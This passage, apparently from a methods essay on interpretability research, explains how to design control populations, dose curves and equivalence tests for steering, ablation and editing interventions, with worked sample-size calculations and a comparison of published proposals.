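The site puts the threshold at 1 and both the plateau and the onset at 5. A researcher who measured only accuracy at strength 20 would report a gain of 6 points and miss that perplexity had more than doubled.

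The onset depends on how much damage the researcher will accept. The window ends before strength 2 if a rise of 0.5 in perplexity is too much, and between strengths 2 and 5 if a rise of 2 is acceptable. Researchers therefore need to choose the limit before they see the curve.

The site also defines a selectivity index, the effect on the target divided by the effect on the control. At strength 2 this is 7.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 10. The site compares this with a convention in drug development that anything below 10 is not selective. But the 7.1 is an accuracy gain in percentage points and the 0.7 is in units of perplexity. Writing the gain as 0.071 would reduce the index to about 0.1 without changing either effect. The index makes sense only if both effects are on the same scale, as in Su and colleagues' measure of leak in unlearning.

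Measured curves are often less regular. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) measured them for five traits and found a clear window for only two, autonomy and deference. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a different behaviour at high ones. At every strength, steering for persistence or risk calibration only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. Even the windows for autonomy and deference run from a weak effect to a collapse in behaviour, and other abilities may well suffer before the collapse.

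Strength is harder to define for ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts replacement values on a common dose scale, where 1 leaves a component as it was, 0 sets it midway between its values for two kinds of input, and −1 gives it the value for the other kind. If a head outputs 6 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, replacing either value with 5 is a dose of 0. Replacing either with zero is a dose of −5 for plural subjects and +5 for singular ones, far outside the head's usual range. A curve from no ablation to "full" ablation can therefore cover very different dose ranges depending on the method.

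### Five questions for each proposal

| Proposal | Control populations | Control interventions | Matched on | Fixed in advance | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | A separate set of prompts | Not required | Not applicable | The prompts; thresholds vary by task | Change below a threshold |
| Mechanistic Validity | An unrelated task, and a related one for the selectivity index | Random components | Number of components | Only the rule for matching circuits across models | Target changes substantially more than control |
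| Lin and Liu | Not required | Not required | Not applicable | Not required | Authors state and examine their assumptions |
| *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* | Held-out data; varied benchmarks for steering | Random models, scrambled labels, shuffled weights | Not stated | Not required | Result gets worse on null baselines |
| Noël | Not required | Dictionaries trained in other ways | Size of the change to the activations | Not required | No pass mark |

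Unlike STEERCHECK, none of the five asks researchers to match control interventions by how much they disturb the model's predictions. Mechanistic Validity comes closest to requiring both kinds of control. It warns that an unrelated task such as arithmetic is an easy test for a language circuit, but its specificity criterion alone accepts such a task.

The column on fixing things in advance has the weakest entries. A sixth proposal, by Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, is stricter. It requires researchers to register a prediction before they generate the test data, then intervene with controls and a dose curve. *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) is a practical example. Before data collection, it archived pass criteria that a program could check. It also counted one type of result only if untreated control models scored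 within two standard deviations of chance, a condition added after a faulty analysis had produced a significant result by itself.

### Showing that nothing changed

A pass mark needs particular care when the desired result is no change. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a test too small to detect harm would find no statistically significant drop on the control population even if the intervention caused one. Researchers sometimes conclude from such a result that the intervention did no harm, but the result alone doesn't show this.

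An equivalence test deals with this by requiring the researcher to show that any change is small. The researcher sets a margin, the largest change that would be negligible in practice, and the intervention passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies inside it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares the accuracy of different methods, uses a 90% interval and a preregistered margin of 2 percentage points. A 90% interval is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss as large as the margin and one to rule out a gain that large.

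Suppose a researcher wants to show that an edit leaves accuracy on a control population unchanged to within 2 points. The model answers every question before and after the edit. A question scores −1 if the answer goes from right to wrong, +1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. If 2% of questions change in each direction, the average change is zero and the standard deviation is √0.04, or 0.2. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is

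```
n = ( (1.645 + 1.282) × 0.2 / 0.02 )² ≈ 860
```

where 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing when nothing has really changed.

The interval extends about 1.1 points either side of the measured change with 860 questions, and 3.3 points with 100. With fewer than about 270 questions, the edit would fail even if the measured change were zero. Even 860 questions are enough only if the true change is very close to zero. An edit that truly lowers the score by 1 point, well inside the margin, would pass only about 43% of the time.

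The required number also depends on how many answers change, even if the gains and losses cancel out:

| Margin | Questions needed if 4% of answers change | Questions needed if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 860 | 4,280 |
| 1 point | 3,430 | 17,130 |

An edit that changes 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right has clearly disturbed the control population, even though accuracy is unchanged. Researchers should therefore report how many answers changed as well as the average accuracy. If they care only about damage, they can use a non-inferiority test, which ignores gains and would need about 620 questions in the first example. If they claim specificity, they need the two-sided version, because an unexpected improvement is also a side effect.

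Using several control populations makes it harder for an edit to pass. With five independent populations of 860 questions each, a harmless edit would pass all five only a third of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,340 questions per population.

The equivalence margin can decide whether two networks count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared networks that differ in how they route each token to specialised parts. Five of ten pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. To check that the test could detect a real difference, the experiment also included a different type of router. Its loss was 0.033 lower, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.041. It correctly failed the equivalence test at a margin of 0.03, but would have passed at the widest margin, 0.05.

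If researchers didn't set an equivalence margin in advance, they can report the smallest margin the data would have satisfied. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a figure as a limit on how large the effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. In one comparison, the estimate was only −0.08 standard deviations, but the smallest margin was 0.43, so the paper calls the result inconclusive.

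The same reasoning applies to scores other than accuracy. KL divergence cannot be negative, so only the upper end of its interval has to be below the threshold. Zhang compared the average over 32 prompts with a threshold of 0.001 and did not require an interval. A run that barely passed could therefore have failed on another 32 prompts.

### Objections to standard control sets

No finite set of controls can cover everything a model does, which limits what a researcher can claim after a pass, but controls are still worth running. Zhang's formal definition of successful control applies only to the prompts tested, and Mechanistic Validity suggests wording such as "selectivity untested" for experiments without a control. Drawing questions at random from a defined population supports a claim about that whole population, and including populations at several distances from the target covers the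 places where earlier studies found most damage.

Controls also require compute. A dose curve with seven strengths, three populations (the target, a near control and a distant control), one real intervention and 20 random ones takes 7 × 3 × 21 = 441 evaluations, or nearly 380,000 answers from the model if each evaluation has 860 questions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* acknowledges that exhaustive testing becomes prohibitive for the largest models. But researchers can reduce the total to 81 evaluations by running the random interventions only at the strength they plan to use. Shams for unlearning still require a lot of compute, but some of the other proposed checks require much less. Noël's correction takes one line of code, and the experiment that tests it takes an afternoon on one graphics processor. Sequential tests, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies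 to this kind of research, stay valid however often researchers look at the results, so they can stop an experiment once the interval is narrow enough.

The objection about tuning seems harder to answer. Once a control set is public, researchers will choose or train methods that do well on it. Even choosing among methods, without training on the set, can mislead them. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of an edit, each of which truly lowers the score on the control population by 3 points. The researcher tests each version on 100 questions, and the change in score has a standard deviation of 20 points per question. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to raise the score by about 0.7 points on average. Testing that version on new questions would reveal the loss.

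Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* says that the framework "cannot be gamed" because it gives no overall score and strong evidence of one type can't make up for a lack of another. This prevents one kind of gaming, but researchers could still tune a method to each published control separately. Written requirements can also be met superficially. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill in the section on assumptions with standard phrases, and they want reviewers to check its substance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

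A better defence is to publish the recipe for the controls and generate new questions for each study. For fact editing, this would be easy to do with CounterFact's recipe. Even with new questions, a method can suit the recipe, as SCAN's choice of features suits CounterFact's recipe. At least one control population should therefore differ in kind from those used to develop the method. Ideally, someone other than the method's developers should choose it.
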